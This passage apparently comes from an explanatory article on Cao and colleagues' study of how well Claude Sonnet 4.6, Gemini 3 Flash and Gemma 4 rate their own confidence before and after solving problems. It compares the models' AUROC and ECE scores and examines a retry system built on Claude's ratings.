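| Gemma 4 | 0.655 | 0.518 | 0.699 | 0.044 |

After solving, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but only Claude was well calibrated. On the combined score, AUROC ranks Gemini first, Claude second and Gemma third, and ECE reverses that order. With only 100 problems, some of these differences could be due to chance.

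Cao and colleagues classify Gemma's metacognitive signal as absent. That seems too strong, since Gemma's rating after solving and its combined score both pass their AUROC test. Gemma fails on the AUROC of its rating before solving (0.534) and on the ECE of both original ratings.

Claude was the only model that passed every test, so Cao and colleagues chose it for a system that uses the ratings to decide when to retry a problem. The system raised Claude's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 problems. It did not use the ratings to choose among attempts, because attempts at the same problem received similar ratings. On a subset of 100 problems, picking the highest-rated attempt gave 44% accuracy, the same as a single attempt.

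The requirement for well-calibrated ratings may have excluded a good candidate, Gemini. The system passes the original ratings through the trained classifier, which lowered Gemini's ECE to 0.149, just inside the limit. Gemini's combined score also had a higher AUROC than Claude's. Cao and colleagues ran the full system only with Claude, so their results don't show whether AUROC would have led them to a better choice.
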